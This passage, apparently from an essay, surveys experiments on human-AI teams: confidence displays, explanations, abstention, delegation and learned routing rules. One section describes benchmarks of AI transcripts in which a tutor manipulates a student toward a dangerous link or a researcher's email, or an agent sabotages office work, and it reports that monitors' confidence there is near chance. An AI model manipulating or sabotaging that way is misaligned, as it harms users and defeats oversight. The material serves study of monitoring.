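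Every human-AI team outperformed both the person and the AI alone. On the beer reviews, people scored 82% alone and 89% when they saw the AI's recommendation and confidence. Those who also saw reasons for the AI's answer scored 88%. No kind of explanation significantly improved accuracy over showing the confidence score on any of the three tasks.

The averages hide two opposite effects. On the beer reviews and the law-school questions, people who saw reasons for the AI's answer did better when it was right and worse when it was wrong, because the explanations made them rely on it more in both cases. How often people agreed with the AI is a fair measure of reliance here, since everyone working on a task had the same AI and the same items, and only the explanations differed.

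The book reviews were a partial exception. When the AI was wrong about a book review, explaining its answer raised people's accuracy by 5% compared with the confidence score alone. Most of those mistakes were on reviews that people found easy, and the researchers suggest that seeing these errors taught participants to rely on the AI less. In a sample of written comments, 30% of those who judged book reviews reported mostly ignoring the AI, compared with 11% of those who answered law-school questions. But people who can spot a mistake because a review is easy didn't need the AI for that review, and they are less likely to notice a wrong explanation on items they find hard.

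The law-school questions show that a good argument may reveal little about whether an answer is correct. The preparation book explained only the correct answers, so one of the researchers wrote a supporting argument for every wrong option in the same tone and at the same length. A participant who couldn't solve the question herself would therefore see a tidy argument beside the AI's answer, whether that answer was right or wrong.

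The adaptive explanations came closer to showing what the AI did not know. For the reviews, the researchers set the threshold at the AI's median confidence, about 89%, so half of the reviews fell below it. As the researchers intended, people agreed with the AI less often when its confidence was low and they saw reasons for both answers, but their accuracy did not improve significantly.

The AI's error rates help explain why. It was right on 24 of 25 reviews above the threshold and 18 of 25 below it. A person who doubts the AI below the threshold will therefore reject good advice more often than bad, unless she can tell which reviews it got wrong. The second set of reasons might make her suspicious of the AI's answer, but she still has to work out the right one.

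Accuracy did not rise even when one of the researchers, rather than software, chose which phrases to highlight. People liked these explanations, however. On the beer reviews, 70% of those who saw adaptive explanations with these phrases found the AI's help useful, compared with 57% of those who saw only its confidence. Asking users which display they find helpful is therefore a poor way to choose one.

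Every group that had the AI's help saw its confidence scores, so the experiment doesn't show how people would have done with the recommendation alone. About a fifth of the comments mentioned using the scores. Some participants set themselves a threshold, usually between 80% and 100%, below which they tended to distrust the AI.

### Explanations that are wrong or written by a language model

An explanation can also be wrong when the advice is right. *The Impact of Imperfect XAI on Human-AI Decision-Making* (2023) reports a study in which 136 people identified bird species. The researchers varied whether the explanations were correct and how assertive they were, and took account of how much participants knew about birds. Both imperfect explanations and participants' expertise influenced reliance on the AI and the human-AI team's performance.

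In the false chanterelle example, the AI might give the correct label but point to the wrong feature. Karim, who knows what the gills should look like, might reject the label because the reason is wrong. Olga wouldn't notice the mistake and would do better as a result. An explanation meant to show what the AI knows can therefore mislead the person who is able to check it.

Language models can write a fluent explanation for almost any answer. Digital Health Insights describes an experiment that tested such explanations in medical diagnosis. When the AI was right, the explanations improved participants' accuracy by 13.4%, more than the AI's answer alone or examples of similar images. When the AI was wrong, accuracy fell by 21.1% with the explanations and by 14.6% with the answer alone. Participants who read an explanation also often became more confident, whether or not the AI was correct.

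This is the same pattern as with the beer reviews, and the loss was larger than the gain. If both figures are percentage points compared with working alone, an AI with explanations would have to be right more than about 61% of the time to help on average. Many AI systems would be, but a complementary AI would fall short on the kinds of case where it is weak, such as birds in the example, which it gets right only half the time.

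The students who talked with GPT-4.5 were likewise easier to mislead in conversation than with a one-line statement. In each of these experiments, people had few ways to check the AI's reasons, and more text made the AI more persuasive but not more informative.

### Estimating the person's chances as well as the AI's

A confidence score estimates how likely the AI is to be right, but the deference rule also requires a person to know how likely she is to be right herself. If she labels only 50% of mushrooms correctly, she may mistakenly trust herself over an AI that is 60% sure of its label. If she labels 90% of birds correctly, she should keep her own answer even when the AI is 80% sure.

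*Who Should I Trust* describes an attempt to supply the other half. Participants judged from five facts about a person (age, years of education, occupation, marital status and weekly working hours) whether that person earned more than $50,000 a year. The researchers first checked whether they could simply ask participants how sure they were, but in a small study people's stated confidence was unrelated to their accuracy. They estimated each participant's chance of being right in four steps:

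1. The participant judged 20 cases alone.
2. A program inferred rules from her answers, such as "if the person has a degree and works long hours, answer 'more'".
3. She corrected the rules to match how she thought she had decided.
4. For each new case, the program found the 10 most similar cases with known answers, applied her rules to them and counted how often the rules were right.

The last step gives less weight to cases that are less similar. Let *c* be 1 if her rules give the right answer for a known case and 0 if they don't, and let *d* be the distance between that case and the new one. Her estimated chance of being right on the new case is the average over the 10 known cases of

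*wc* + (1 − *w*) × 0.5, where *w* = 2/(2 + *d*).

A known case counts fully if it is identical to the new one and as a coin toss if it is very distant. If her rules are right on 8 of the 10 cases and all 10 are at distance 1, then *w* is 2/3 and the estimate is 70% instead of 80%. She should then follow an AI whose confidence is 75% and overrule one whose confidence is 65%.

In a test with 30 people, the corrected rules predicted 81% of their later answers. In the more important test, on cases that only the person or only the AI got right, the estimates correctly identified which one was right 76% of the time, compared with 67% for a rule of trusting the AI whenever its confidence is above 70%.

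In the main experiment, with 289 people, the researchers used the estimates in three ways. One group saw both estimates next to the AI's recommendation. A second group saw the recommendation immediately if the AI's estimated chance of being right was higher than their own, but otherwise had to answer first. The third group always saw which facts had influenced the AI, but saw its recommendation only if the AI's chance was higher.

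All three groups agreed with the AI more often when its estimated chance of being correct exceeded theirs. They agreed with its wrong answers less often than did people who saw only the AI's confidence, although this difference was only marginally significant for the group that saw both figures. They did not agree with its correct answers significantly less often than those people did. A good display should have this effect, which neither the wording nor the explanations above achieved. Participants' ratings of their trust in the AI did not differ significantly between groups, so a trust questionnaire would not have shown the improvement.

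When the AI was right but the person's estimated chance of being right was higher, the group whose AI recommendation was hidden did worse than the other two groups. These participants also seemed to get used to deciding alone, and made less use of the AI even when it did give advice.

### Why the gain was small

The three groups scored between 75% and 77%, compared with 72% for people working alone and 70% for the AI. People who saw only the AI's confidence did no better than those working alone, also scoring 72%. The improvement over the confidence-only group was significant only for people who sometimes had to answer first (*p* = 0.027), and marginal for the other two groups (*p* = 0.078 each).

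The researchers mainly blamed the small number of cases that only the person or only the AI could get right, and their figures allow a rough check. The AI was right on 14 of the 20 cases. People working alone got about 80% of those right, or 11.2, so the AI was right on about 2.8 cases that people got wrong. People got 14.4 cases right overall, so they were right on about 3.2 of the 6 cases that the AI got wrong.

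| How the team decides | Right answers out of 20 |
|---|---|
| AI alone | 14.0 |
| Person alone | 14.4 |
| Person sees the AI's confidence | 14.4 |
| Person sees or is guided by both estimates | 15.1 to 15.3 |
| Always following whoever has the higher estimate | about 15.8 |
| Perfect chooser | about 17.2 |

In about 6 of the 20 cases, either the person or the AI was right, but not both. Always choosing the right one would have raised the score to 86%, a sizeable gain. The teams fell short of this mainly because the estimates favoured the wrong one in about a quarter of those 6 cases, and to a lesser extent because people didn't follow the estimates. Of those who saw both figures, 25% reported ignoring them and 23% doubted them, including one who said the AI "did not actually know about me".

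Better estimates might therefore help as much as a more complementary AI. They would be easier to get if the person's strengths depended on something visible, such as whether the photograph shows a bird or a mushroom. There is no such visible division when predicting income from five facts, and the AI and the participants probably relied on many of the same facts.

The method also requires a lot of work from its users, who each had to judge 20 cases and edit a set of rules before getting any help. The program needed a large stock of similar cases with known answers. The researchers warn that such rules may not suit text or images, and that too high an estimate could give a doctor false confidence in her own diagnosis.

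### An AI that sometimes gives no answer

An AI can also show where it is weak by declining to answer. If the complementary AI gave no labels for birds, the person in the example would name all the birds herself and get 45 right. Even if she followed the AI on just half of the mushrooms that only one of them gets right, she would score 80%, compared with 70% if the AI also labeled birds and she treated that advice the same way. She wouldn't need to know what the AI was good at, because it would give her no bad advice about birds to reject.

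Much of this benefit would disappear if an AI's missing answers led people to ignore the answers it did give. Wolczynski, Liel and colleagues (2026), in *The Differential Effects of AI Abstention on Advice Acceptance*, tested whether this happens. Their 455 participants made eight decisions about personal finance, such as choosing a credit card or planning for retirement. Each decision had two good options and two or three clearly worse ones. Participants chose an option, read the AI's advice and could then change their choice. They never learned whether they had been right.

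For one group, the AI gave advice on every decision. For the other, it displayed "No advice available" on two of the first six decisions. The researchers told the second group that the AI made recommendations when it judged that its advice would help. On the last two decisions, the AI advised both groups in the same way, always recommending a good option that the participant had not chosen. The table shows how often participants switched to the recommended option.

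| Participants | AI always advised | AI sometimes abstained |
|---|---|---|
| Rated their own financial expertise highly (115 people) | 38.2% | 53.3% |
| All others (340 people) | 73.4% | 68.1% |

People's responses differed significantly between the two rows. The fall among the less confident participants was not significant in the main analysis, so it is uncertain whether abstention put them off. When the two groups are weighted by size, the rise and the fall cancel almost exactly. A company that tested such an AI on a mixed group of users would probably conclude that abstaining made no difference.

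Wolczynski and colleagues found that people's self-rated expertise predicted how they responded when the AI abstained, but their actual skill, measured by their accuracy before advice, did not.

Abstention seems to have prevented a decline in how often people accepted advice, rather than caused a rise. Among self-rated experts who had first chosen a bad option, acceptance fell from 57% early on to 41% later for those who always got advice, and went from 61% to 67% for those whose AI sometimes abstained. These figures rest on only 182 decisions, and the decline was only marginally significant (*p* = 0.082).

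The researchers think that self-rated experts tire of comparing the AI's advice with their own opinion. Those whose AI sometimes abstained reported less mental effort, 2.1 instead of 2.6 on a five-point scale, while the others reported no change. But in the researchers' analysis, the reduced effort accounts for only 2.3 percentage points of the difference in acceptance, which was about 15 points, so most of the effect remains unexplained.

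The comparison may also have a problem. In place of the two missing answers, the group that always got advice was told to choose the other good option, which might irritate a confident participant who had already chosen well. The researchers found no sign that experts who had met more disagreement accepted less advice later, but they had few experts to test this with.

The experiment isolates how people react to missing answers, which is a narrower question than whether abstention shows them what an AI knows. The AI abstained at random and its advice was always sound, so a missing answer was unrelated to its accuracy. The experiment therefore leaves open whether people who saw an AI abstain on birds would conclude that its mushroom labels deserved more trust.

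An AI that abstains whenever its confidence is low, like a confidence score, doesn't account for how accurate the person is. If the AI is right on 60% of some group of mushrooms and the person on 50%, she loses accuracy when it abstains. Wolczynski and colleagues cite earlier work, some of it their own, on systems that abstain according to the strengths of the particular person they advise.

### Language models' expressions of confidence

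A language model can hedge, give reasons, state a percentage or decline to answer, all in a single reply, but it often does none of these when it should. Wolczynski and colleagues, citing Kalai and colleagues (2025), write that developers mostly optimise AI systems to respond every time, even when the response is unlikely to be correct. They also cite a 2026 benchmark by Kirichenko and colleagues, whose main result is its subtitle, "Reasoning LLMs fail on unanswerable questions". A model that answers such questions gives its user no sign of what it does not know.

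OpenAI, in its Model Spec, and Anthropic, in its constitution for Claude, both ask their models to express uncertainty when they have it. How much this helps users depends on whether the models express uncertainty about the answers that are more likely to be wrong.

An AI's overall calibration can mislead in the same way as a person's. If the complementary AI claimed to be 70% sure of every label, it would be perfectly calibrated overall, but the person needs it to be 90% sure of mushrooms and 50% sure of birds. So developers would have to compare a language model's confidence with its accuracy in each subject.

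Users respond to hedges. Wolczynski and colleagues cite a 2024 study by Kim and colleagues in which phrases such as "I'm not sure, but..." reduced overreliance when people were looking up information. They also cite studies in which outright refusals frustrated people, though most of those refusals were for safety reasons rather than lack of knowledge.

Hedges can be useful even if they are unreliable. Suppose the complementary AI hedges on 60% of its wrong labels and 20% of its correct ones, and the person keeps her own answer when it hedges and otherwise takes its label. Out of 100 photographs, the AI hedges on 32, and she gets 24 of those right. The AI gets 56 of the other 68 right, so she scores 80% without having to know that it is better at mushrooms than at birds. If the AI hedged equally often on right and wrong labels, she would score 70% with the same policy.

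## Who should decide which cases go to the person and which to the AI?

In most experiments so far, people saw the AI's answer and then decided whether to use it. Another approach is to decide who handles each case before either sees the other's answer. The person can delegate cases to the AI, the AI can pass cases to the person, or a fixed rule can route every case.

With the complementary AI in the example, all three arrangements score 90% if the birds go to the person and the mushrooms to the AI. She has to look at 50 photographs instead of 100, and a persuasive explanation can't lead her to abandon a correct answer. But she loses the chance to recognise a good answer, as the quiz players sometimes did. Dividing the cases in advance therefore works best when answers are hard to check.

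Let *r* be the share of cases that go to the person, *p* her accuracy on those cases, and *a* the accuracy the AI would have had on them. Compared with leaving everything to the AI, the team gains

*r*(*p* − *a*).

In the example, that is 0.5 × (0.9 − 0.5), or 20 percentage points. Whoever divides the cases has to estimate both *p* and *a*, but an AI usually has no information about the person.

Suppose an AI correctly names 75% of birds and 60% of mushrooms, while a person correctly names 90% of birds and 50% of mushrooms. The AI hands the person every photograph on which it is less than 70% sure. If its confidence matches its accuracy, it keeps the birds and gives her the mushrooms, even though she is better than the AI at birds and worse at mushrooms. With equal numbers of each, the team scores 62.5%, which is worse than the person alone (70%) or the AI alone (67.5%). If the person took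 the birds and the AI took the mushrooms, the team would score 75%.

### When people choose what to delegate

In *When Life Gives You AI, Will You Turn It Into A Market for Lemons?*, Erlei, Cau and colleagues (2026) tested how well people delegate when some of the available AI systems are bad. Their 330 participants judged whether moles were cancerous, whether to approve loans and whether hotel reviews were genuine, with ten decisions of each kind. For each decision, they could answer themselves or delegate to one of ten simulated systems, without seeing its answer first. They then learned whether the answer was right. Good systems were right 90% of the time and bad ones 15%. Ten new systems replaced the old ones after every decision, so nobody could find a good one and keep using it.

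Some participants saw only the systems' names. Others also saw an accuracy score for each system, which was informative but imperfect because about a third of the poor systems had a high score too. The researchers expected people to be right about 55% of the time on their own. The table compares that figure with the systems' accuracy and shows how often people delegated.

| Poor systems among the ten | Accuracy of a system picked at random | Accuracy of one picked from those with a high score | Decisions delegated | Delegations to a poor system, without and with scores |
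|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 67.5% | 81% | 60% | 32%, 6% |
| 6 | 45% | 65% | 48% | 57%, 35% |
| 9 | 22.5% | 34% | 33% | 92%, 85% |

Someone who is right 55% of the time should delegate every decision when three systems are poor and none when nine systems are poor. People did delegate less when more systems were poor, but by much less than they should have. Without scores, they had to work out from feedback how many systems were poor, and their estimates hardly improved over 30 decisions.

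The scores changed which systems people chose, but had no significant effect on how often they delegated. With three poor systems, seeing the scores added about 1.2 right answers per ten decisions, and with six, it added about 0.8. With nine, most of the high-scoring systems were also poor, and the improvement was not significant.

Another 30 people also saw a rating of each system's data quality, which identified the one good system among nine poor ones. They still delegated only 57.7% of their decisions, and 7.7% of those delegations went to a poor system, so the good system handled about 53% of all decisions. People got about five fewer answers right out of 30 than they would have by delegating everything to the good system.

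Erlei and colleagues suggest that these participants overrated their own judgment, wanted to stay in control or distrusted AI, but they did not test these explanations. People who were more familiar with a task delegated less, which is consistent with overrating their own judgment. They may also have judged their own skill reasonably well, since on loans and reviews, people who could expect to do better than the systems generally delegated less.

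The experiment mainly tests whether people are willing to delegate, and less how well they divide the work. A good system was equally accurate on all three tasks, so nobody had to work out which cases suited it. People still made many decisions themselves, as they had with the forecasts for Meemmaseed.

### Leaving the confident cases to the AI

A routing rule doesn't depend on anyone's willingness to delegate. The simplest rule, which is also the usual way for an AI to delegate, is to accept the AI's answer if its confidence is above a threshold and otherwise send the case to a person. *Human-AI Complementarity* (Jain, Bridgers and colleagues, 2025) cites work by Fügener and colleagues in which delegation based on confidence made image classification more accurate than the AI was alone.

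One reason for such a rule is that people can make an AI's answers worse when it is confident. *Research Shows Human-AI Shortcomings–and How to Fix Them* (Krass, 2025) is an interview with Alex Moehring, who also worked on the study of radiologists. In another experiment, Moehring and his colleagues gave fact-checkers an AI's estimate of the probability that a statement was true. When the AI was very confident, the fact-checkers did worse than the AI would have done alone. They sometimes overruled it even when it gave a statement a 95% chance of being true.

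If an AI is right about 95 of 100 such statements, a person who overrules it ten times has to be right at least six times to improve the result. But the AI made only five errors, so even a person who caught all of them would also reverse five correct answers and break even. Missing any of the errors would make the result worse.

Moehring says that the fact-checkers failed to use the AI well mostly because they overrated their own information, and the radiologists almost entirely because they gave the AI too little weight. A rule that lets the AI decide the cases where it is confident prevents both errors on those cases, because nobody can overrule it.

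### A threshold that worked

Jain and colleagues tested a threshold on 1,918 sentences written by Google's Gemini models. They trained an AI to judge whether each sentence was accurate by searching the web for evidence and assessing each claim. They ran it 50 times per sentence, took the most common verdict, and used the share of runs that gave that verdict as the AI's confidence. People recruited online judged the same sentences independently, and the majority decided.

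The AI was right on 87.7% of sentences, and the majority answer from people was right on 80.6%. But on the 280 sentences where the AI's confidence was 62% or lower, it was right only 60.5% of the time, compared with 71.3% for people. Sending those sentences to people raised overall accuracy by 1.6 points, to 89.3%. The formula predicts the same gain, since the 280 sentences are 14.6% of the total and people were 10.8 points more accurate on them.

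The researchers chose the threshold because it did well on the same sentences they used to measure the gain, so the measured gain is probably a little too high. But a range of other thresholds also gave better results than using the AI alone.

They then asked whether the AI could help people with the sentences that were difficult for it. The AI had been less accurate than people on these sentences, so seeing its verdict might have misled them. Ten groups, averaging 72 people each, saw different parts of its work or none of it. Accuracy improved significantly only when people saw the search results and quotations the AI had selected, without its reasoning or verdict. Their accuracy was then 73.3%, compared with 69.3% for individuals without help.

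With this evidence, people were more accurate on sentences the AI had judged correctly (79.3% instead of 71.3%) and no less accurate on the others. Adding the AI's reasoning and verdict raised accuracy to about 85% on the sentences it had judged correctly, but significantly lowered accuracy on those it had got wrong. People can use a quotation to check a claim even if the AI drew the wrong conclusion from it.

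In a larger follow-up, the majority vote of people shown evidence was right on 84.5% of the 280 difficult sentences, which brought overall accuracy to 91.3%. Practice may explain part of that improvement, because these people worked later than the unassisted group and some had taken part in earlier rounds. In a round after that, unassisted individuals were right on 82.7% of all sentences, up from 75.1% at the start, and routing difficult sentences to unassisted people gave an overall accuracy of 90.3%. By then the evidence no longer made a significant difference, and showing people the AI's full reasoning, verdict and confidence made them less accurate.

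### A wider test

Fact-checking suited confidence-based routing because people did better than the AI when it was unsure. *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (Xu, Dahmani and colleagues, 2026), also led by Jain, tested it on a much more varied set of questions. The AI was GPT-5-mini, a smaller version of OpenAI's 2025 model GPT-5, and the people were 420 online workers without special expertise in the subjects.

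The researchers collected 1,886 items from nine sources and left out one source on which the AI was right 98.3% of the time. Of the remaining 1,586 items, they used 634 to adjust the confidence scores and set thresholds, and tested the rules on the other 952. This is stricter than choosing thresholds on the test items. Some of the rules used people's confidence, which is available only after a person has answered, so those rules would not save anyone work.

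The table shows results for five of the sources. In the last two, the question was whether an AI in a transcript was behaving suspiciously, for example by steering a student towards a dangerous link or carrying out sabotage during an ordinary office task.

| Items | Majority of people | AI | Best rule overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Factual questions (FACTS Search) | 69.4% | 86.7% | 88.3% |
| Graduate-level science (GPQA Diamond) | 44.3% | 68.2% | 69.3% |
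| Specialist questions (Humanity's Last Exam) | 12.5% | 19.3% | 19.3% |
| Manipulation by a tutor (Hidden Agenda) | 83.3% | 81.7% | 81.7% |
| Sabotage by an agent (SHADE-Arena) | 42.2% | 57.8% | 57.8% |
| All 952 test items | 49.9% | 68.9% | 69.3% |

The total gain of 0.4 percentage points amounts to four items, three factual questions and one science question. The study was far too small to distinguish such a difference from chance. Xu and colleagues estimate that it had a 5.4% probability of detecting an effect of this size.

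The rules sent at least 93% of items to the AI. People answered 49.9% of items correctly, but the AI also got most of those right. People were right and the AI wrong on only 8.9% of items, so a rule that always chose correctly between them would have scored about 78%. Participants could use the Internet and other AI tools as long as they didn't rely on them exclusively, which may have made their answers more like GPT-5-mini's.

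### Why confidence did not find the right items

The rules captured only a small part of the possible 8.9-point gain. Xu and colleagues attribute this to the AI's confidence, which they found to be similar for right and wrong answers. Their detailed results suggest two separate problems, depending on the kind of question.

Across the whole benchmark, the AI's confidence helped distinguish its right answers from its wrong ones. In one analysis, when a right answer and a wrong answer were picked at random, the right one had higher confidence about 81% of the time. But the questions the AI was unsure about were mostly hard for people too. On the 122 test items where the AI was least confident relative to other items from the same source, it was right 37.7% of the time, and the majority answer from people was right 35.2% of the time. Sending all of those items to people would have made the team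 slightly less accurate. In the fact-checking study, by contrast, people were almost 11 points more accurate than the AI where it was unsure.

On the transcripts, the AI's confidence was no better than a coin toss for picking the right answer from a pair. Calibration can lower confidence that is too high on average, but no adjustment can separate right answers from wrong ones when their confidence scores look alike.

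This matters because the researchers consider the transcripts the most promising place for people to contribute. People and the AI disagreed on 60% of the sabotage transcripts, but this is weaker evidence than it seems, because someone tossing a coin would disagree with the AI half the time. Always choosing the right answer when either the AI or the coin had it would give a score of about 79%, compared with about 80% for the AI and the people in the study.

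The kinds of item each party got right provide better evidence. In the tutoring transcripts, people noticed social manipulation, such as a tutor trying to get a researcher's email address, while the AI detected technical threats, such as suspicious links. In the sabotage transcripts, people recognised familiar kinds of fraud, and the AI detected wrong amounts hidden in routine payments. All 12 factual questions that only people got right needed just one fact, while those that only the AI got right required combining several.

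A rule could use such differences, for example by sending bird items to one party and mushroom items to the other. It could also use the number of facts a question requires, which is often clear before anyone answers. Sorting transcripts by whether they contain manipulation or a technical threat is harder, because recognising the threat is the task itself. The researchers found these patterns by reading items whose answers they already knew, and some groups were small, so the patterns need testing on new items.

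### Showing people the AI's two likeliest answers

For 191 of the items on which the AI was least confident, Xu and colleagues also showed people the AI's two most likely answers, each with a short explanation. On the 122 test items, this raised individuals' accuracy from 28.4% to 38.3%, slightly above the AI's 37.7%.

| Items | People without help | People shown two answers |
|---|---|---|
| AI's own answer right (46) | 43.5% | 60.9% |
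| AI's own answer wrong (76) | 19.3% | 24.6% |

Only the improvement in the first row was statistically significant. People adopted the AI's suggestion 77% of the time when it was right and 61% when it was wrong, which the researchers describe as overreliance. Even so, their overall accuracy on the second group of items was not measurably lower than it had been without help. The suggestions mainly helped people reach answers the AI already had, so they were of little use to a team that could have taken those answers directly from the AI. Across all 952 items, routing with this help again scored 69.3%.

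Showing two suggestions could still help when the AI's first choice is wrong, if the second is right and people recognise it. But people got some items wrong even though the second suggestion was correct, and the researchers suspect that they settled on the first and discounted the second.

The researchers also let the AI delegate parts of a question. It divided each one into about nine smaller tasks, answered them, gave a person the ones where its confidence was below 80%, and combined the results. This helped with some questions that required several independent facts. The method failed on all 17 transcripts because the AI divided up the topic of the conversation and left out the question people were supposed to answer. It turned one transcript about a malicious link into ten tasks about gardening. A person who receives only the parts an AI is unsure of can't correct a mistake in how it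 divided the work.

### Learning to defer

A threshold on the AI's confidence leaves out the person's accuracy, which the deference rule also requires. *Learning to defer* takes it into account by training a routing rule on examples of both the AI's and the person's answers. One model, the *classifier*, labels each case, and a second, the *rejector*, decides whether to use that label or give the case to the person.

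If both models work well, the rejector compares how likely the person and the AI each are to be right on a case. The table applies this method to four photographs, using invented probabilities, and contrasts it with a rule that sends a photograph to the person when the AI's confidence is below 70%.

| Photograph | AI's chance of being right | Person's chance | Threshold sends it to | Learned rule sends it to |
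|---|---|---|---|---|
| Robin | 50% | 90% | Person | Person |
| False chanterelle | 90% | 50% | AI | AI |
| Badly blurred mushroom | 45% | 30% | Person | AI |
| Mushroom she has picked since childhood | 85% | 98% | AI | Person |

The threshold gets the last two cases wrong because it doesn't account for the person's chances of being right. Like the blurred mushroom, many items in the wider test were hard for the AI but no easier for people.

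*Forming Effective Human-AI Teams* (Hemmer, Schellhammer and colleagues, 2022) traces how researchers developed the method of dividing cases between a person and an AI. Raghu and colleagues trained a classifier in the usual way and a separate model to predict the expert's errors, then gave each case to the classifier or the expert depending on which model was less uncertain. Madras and colleagues, and later Wilder and colleagues, trained the classifier and the deferral system together, so that the classifier could specialise in what the expert found difficult.

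Joint training aims to reduce the team's errors. For a single case, let *s* be 1 if the AI answers and 0 if the person does, and let *e* be 1 for a wrong answer and 0 for a right one. The team's error is then

*s* × *e*(AI) + (1 − *s*) × *e*(person).

A computer can't easily minimise the team's errors directly, because the loss on each case is either 0 or 1. A small improvement to either model usually changes no answer, so the loss stays the same and can't guide training. Researchers therefore minimise a smoother substitute, called a surrogate loss. Mozannar and Sontag derived a *consistent* one, which means that, with enough data and a flexible enough model, minimising it also minimises the team's errors.

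The version in *Forming Effective Human-AI Teams* is easy to follow for one person and one AI:

1. Collect cases with known answers, along with the person's own answer to each.
2. For each case, the classifier gives the correct label a probability *c*, and the rejector gives the classifier a weight *w* and the person a weight 1 − *w*.
3. Let *h* be 1 if the person was right and 0 if she was wrong. The team's probability for the correct label is *wc* + (1 − *w*)*h*.
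4. The loss is −ln(*wc* + (1 − *w*)*h*), which is zero if that probability is 1 and grows as it falls.
5. Adjust both models slightly to reduce the loss, and repeat over all the cases.
6. In use, give each new case to the party with the larger weight, who answers alone.

Ordinary training uses the loss −ln *c*, which does not take the person into account. The table shows how this changes what the classifier learns. The last two columns show how fast the loss falls as *c* rises, so a larger number means training pushes harder to improve the classifier on that photograph.

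| Photograph | Person's label | *c* | *w* | Team's probability | Push in joint training | Push in ordinary training |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mushroom | Wrong | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.25 | 2.0 | 2.0 |
| Bird, early in training | Right | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.75 | 0.67 | 2.0 |
| Bird, later in training | Right | 0.5 | 0.1 | 0.95 | 0.11 | 2.0 |

All three photographs count equally in ordinary training, but in joint training the mushroom counts three times as much as the bird from the start. As the rejector learns to give birds to the person, the classifier's mistakes on birds count less and less in training.

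This can make a less accurate AI the better partner. Suppose a developer can build an AI that is right on 80% of both birds and mushrooms, or one that is right on 55% of birds and 95% of mushrooms. The first is more accurate overall (80% compared with 75%), but if the person names the birds, the team scores 85% with the first AI and 92.5% with the second. The complementary classifier in the distorted-picture experiment lost some accuracy in a similar way. The loss is worthwhile only if the person gets the cases they handle better than the AI.

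### Several experts

Many hospitals have several radiologists, who may be good at different things. *Forming Effective Human-AI Teams* extends the method by giving the allocation system a weight for every expert as well as for the classifier. Each case goes to the expert or classifier with the largest weight, and the classifier specialises in cases that none of the experts handles well.

The researchers first tested this with simulated experts. In one test, two experts each recognised 90 of 100 kinds of picture perfectly and guessed on the rest. The team became more accurate when the kinds the two experts knew overlapped less, although neither expert had improved. An earlier method for several experts did not benefit, because it simply sent cases to the best one.

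They then used chest X-ray readings by real radiologists, who had to say whether part of the lung looked abnormally dense. The table shows the results for four pairs of radiologists.

| Pair | More accurate radiologist | Ordinary classifier alone | Team of two radiologists and AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 95.3% | 83.1% | 95.5% |
| B | 91.0% | 84.7% | 91.7% |
| C | 88.8% | 84.6% | 90.4% |
| D | 91.3% | 83.6% | 91.5% |

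Each team did better than its best member, though only pair C gained more than a percentage point. The gains were small partly because the radiologists were already much more accurate than the classifier, which left few cases where it could help.

For pair A, the classifier became very specialised. It was right on 97.7% of the X-rays the system gave it, compared with 78.9% and 96.4% for the two radiologists. But on the X-rays the system gave to one of the radiologists, the classifier would have been right only 31.9% of the time, which is worse than a coin toss, since the question has two possible answers. Letting the classifier take over her cases while she was on holiday would be dangerous, despite its high accuracy on its own cases.

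The researchers calculated the team's accuracy from readings the radiologists had already made, so nobody in this test received cases from the system. A radiologist who knew that an AI had sent her only the cases it could not handle might read them more carefully, or might tire faster because none were easy.

### What a learned rule needs

The method requires the experts' own answers as well as the correct ones, and the version for several experts requires every expert to label every training case. The X-ray study could test only pairs of radiologists because too few images had readings from the same three. A new employee would have no such answers on record.

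It also assumes that people's skill stays the same. The fact-checkers who judged Gemini's sentences became almost 8 points more accurate between the first and last rounds, so a rule based on their early answers would have underestimated them. If the person in the example learned to name 95% of mushrooms, a rule trained on her old answers would still send them all to an AI that names 90% correctly. The team would score 90% instead of 92.5%. Her progress would also go unnoticed, since she would no longer label any mushrooms. Giving her a random sample of mushrooms would reveal the change, but it would add some errors if she had not improved.

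Changes to the AI cause the same problem. If a new version is better at birds, or its confidence scores mean something different, a threshold chosen for the old version could send the wrong cases to people.

### Stronger models and expert participants

GPT-5-mini was not the strongest model of its time, and newer, considerably more capable models leave fewer errors for people to correct. On the source that Xu and colleagues left out, where the AI was right 98.3% of the time, even perfect routing could have raised accuracy by less than 2 points. The items came largely from public benchmarks, so some may have been in GPT-5-mini's training data. If so, people might have more to add on new questions than the results suggest.

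Routing could still be useful with a stronger model. If the model's confidence were also a better guide to its mistakes, people could concentrate on the cases it was likely to get wrong, and a routing rule might capture a larger share of the potential gain, though that gain would be smaller. But a confidence threshold would miss any mistakes the model made with high confidence, like those in the transcripts.

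Expert participants would change *p* instead of *a*. The 122 items with low confidence made up about 13% of the test set, and the majority of laypeople were right on 35.2% of them. If experts had been right on 60%, sending them all of these items would have raised the team's accuracy by about 3 points, several times the gain the study found. Such a gain is most plausible for the graduate-level science and specialist questions, which laypeople could seldom answer. But a chemist may know no more than a layperson about a Scarlatti sonata, so each question would have to go to an expert in the right field.
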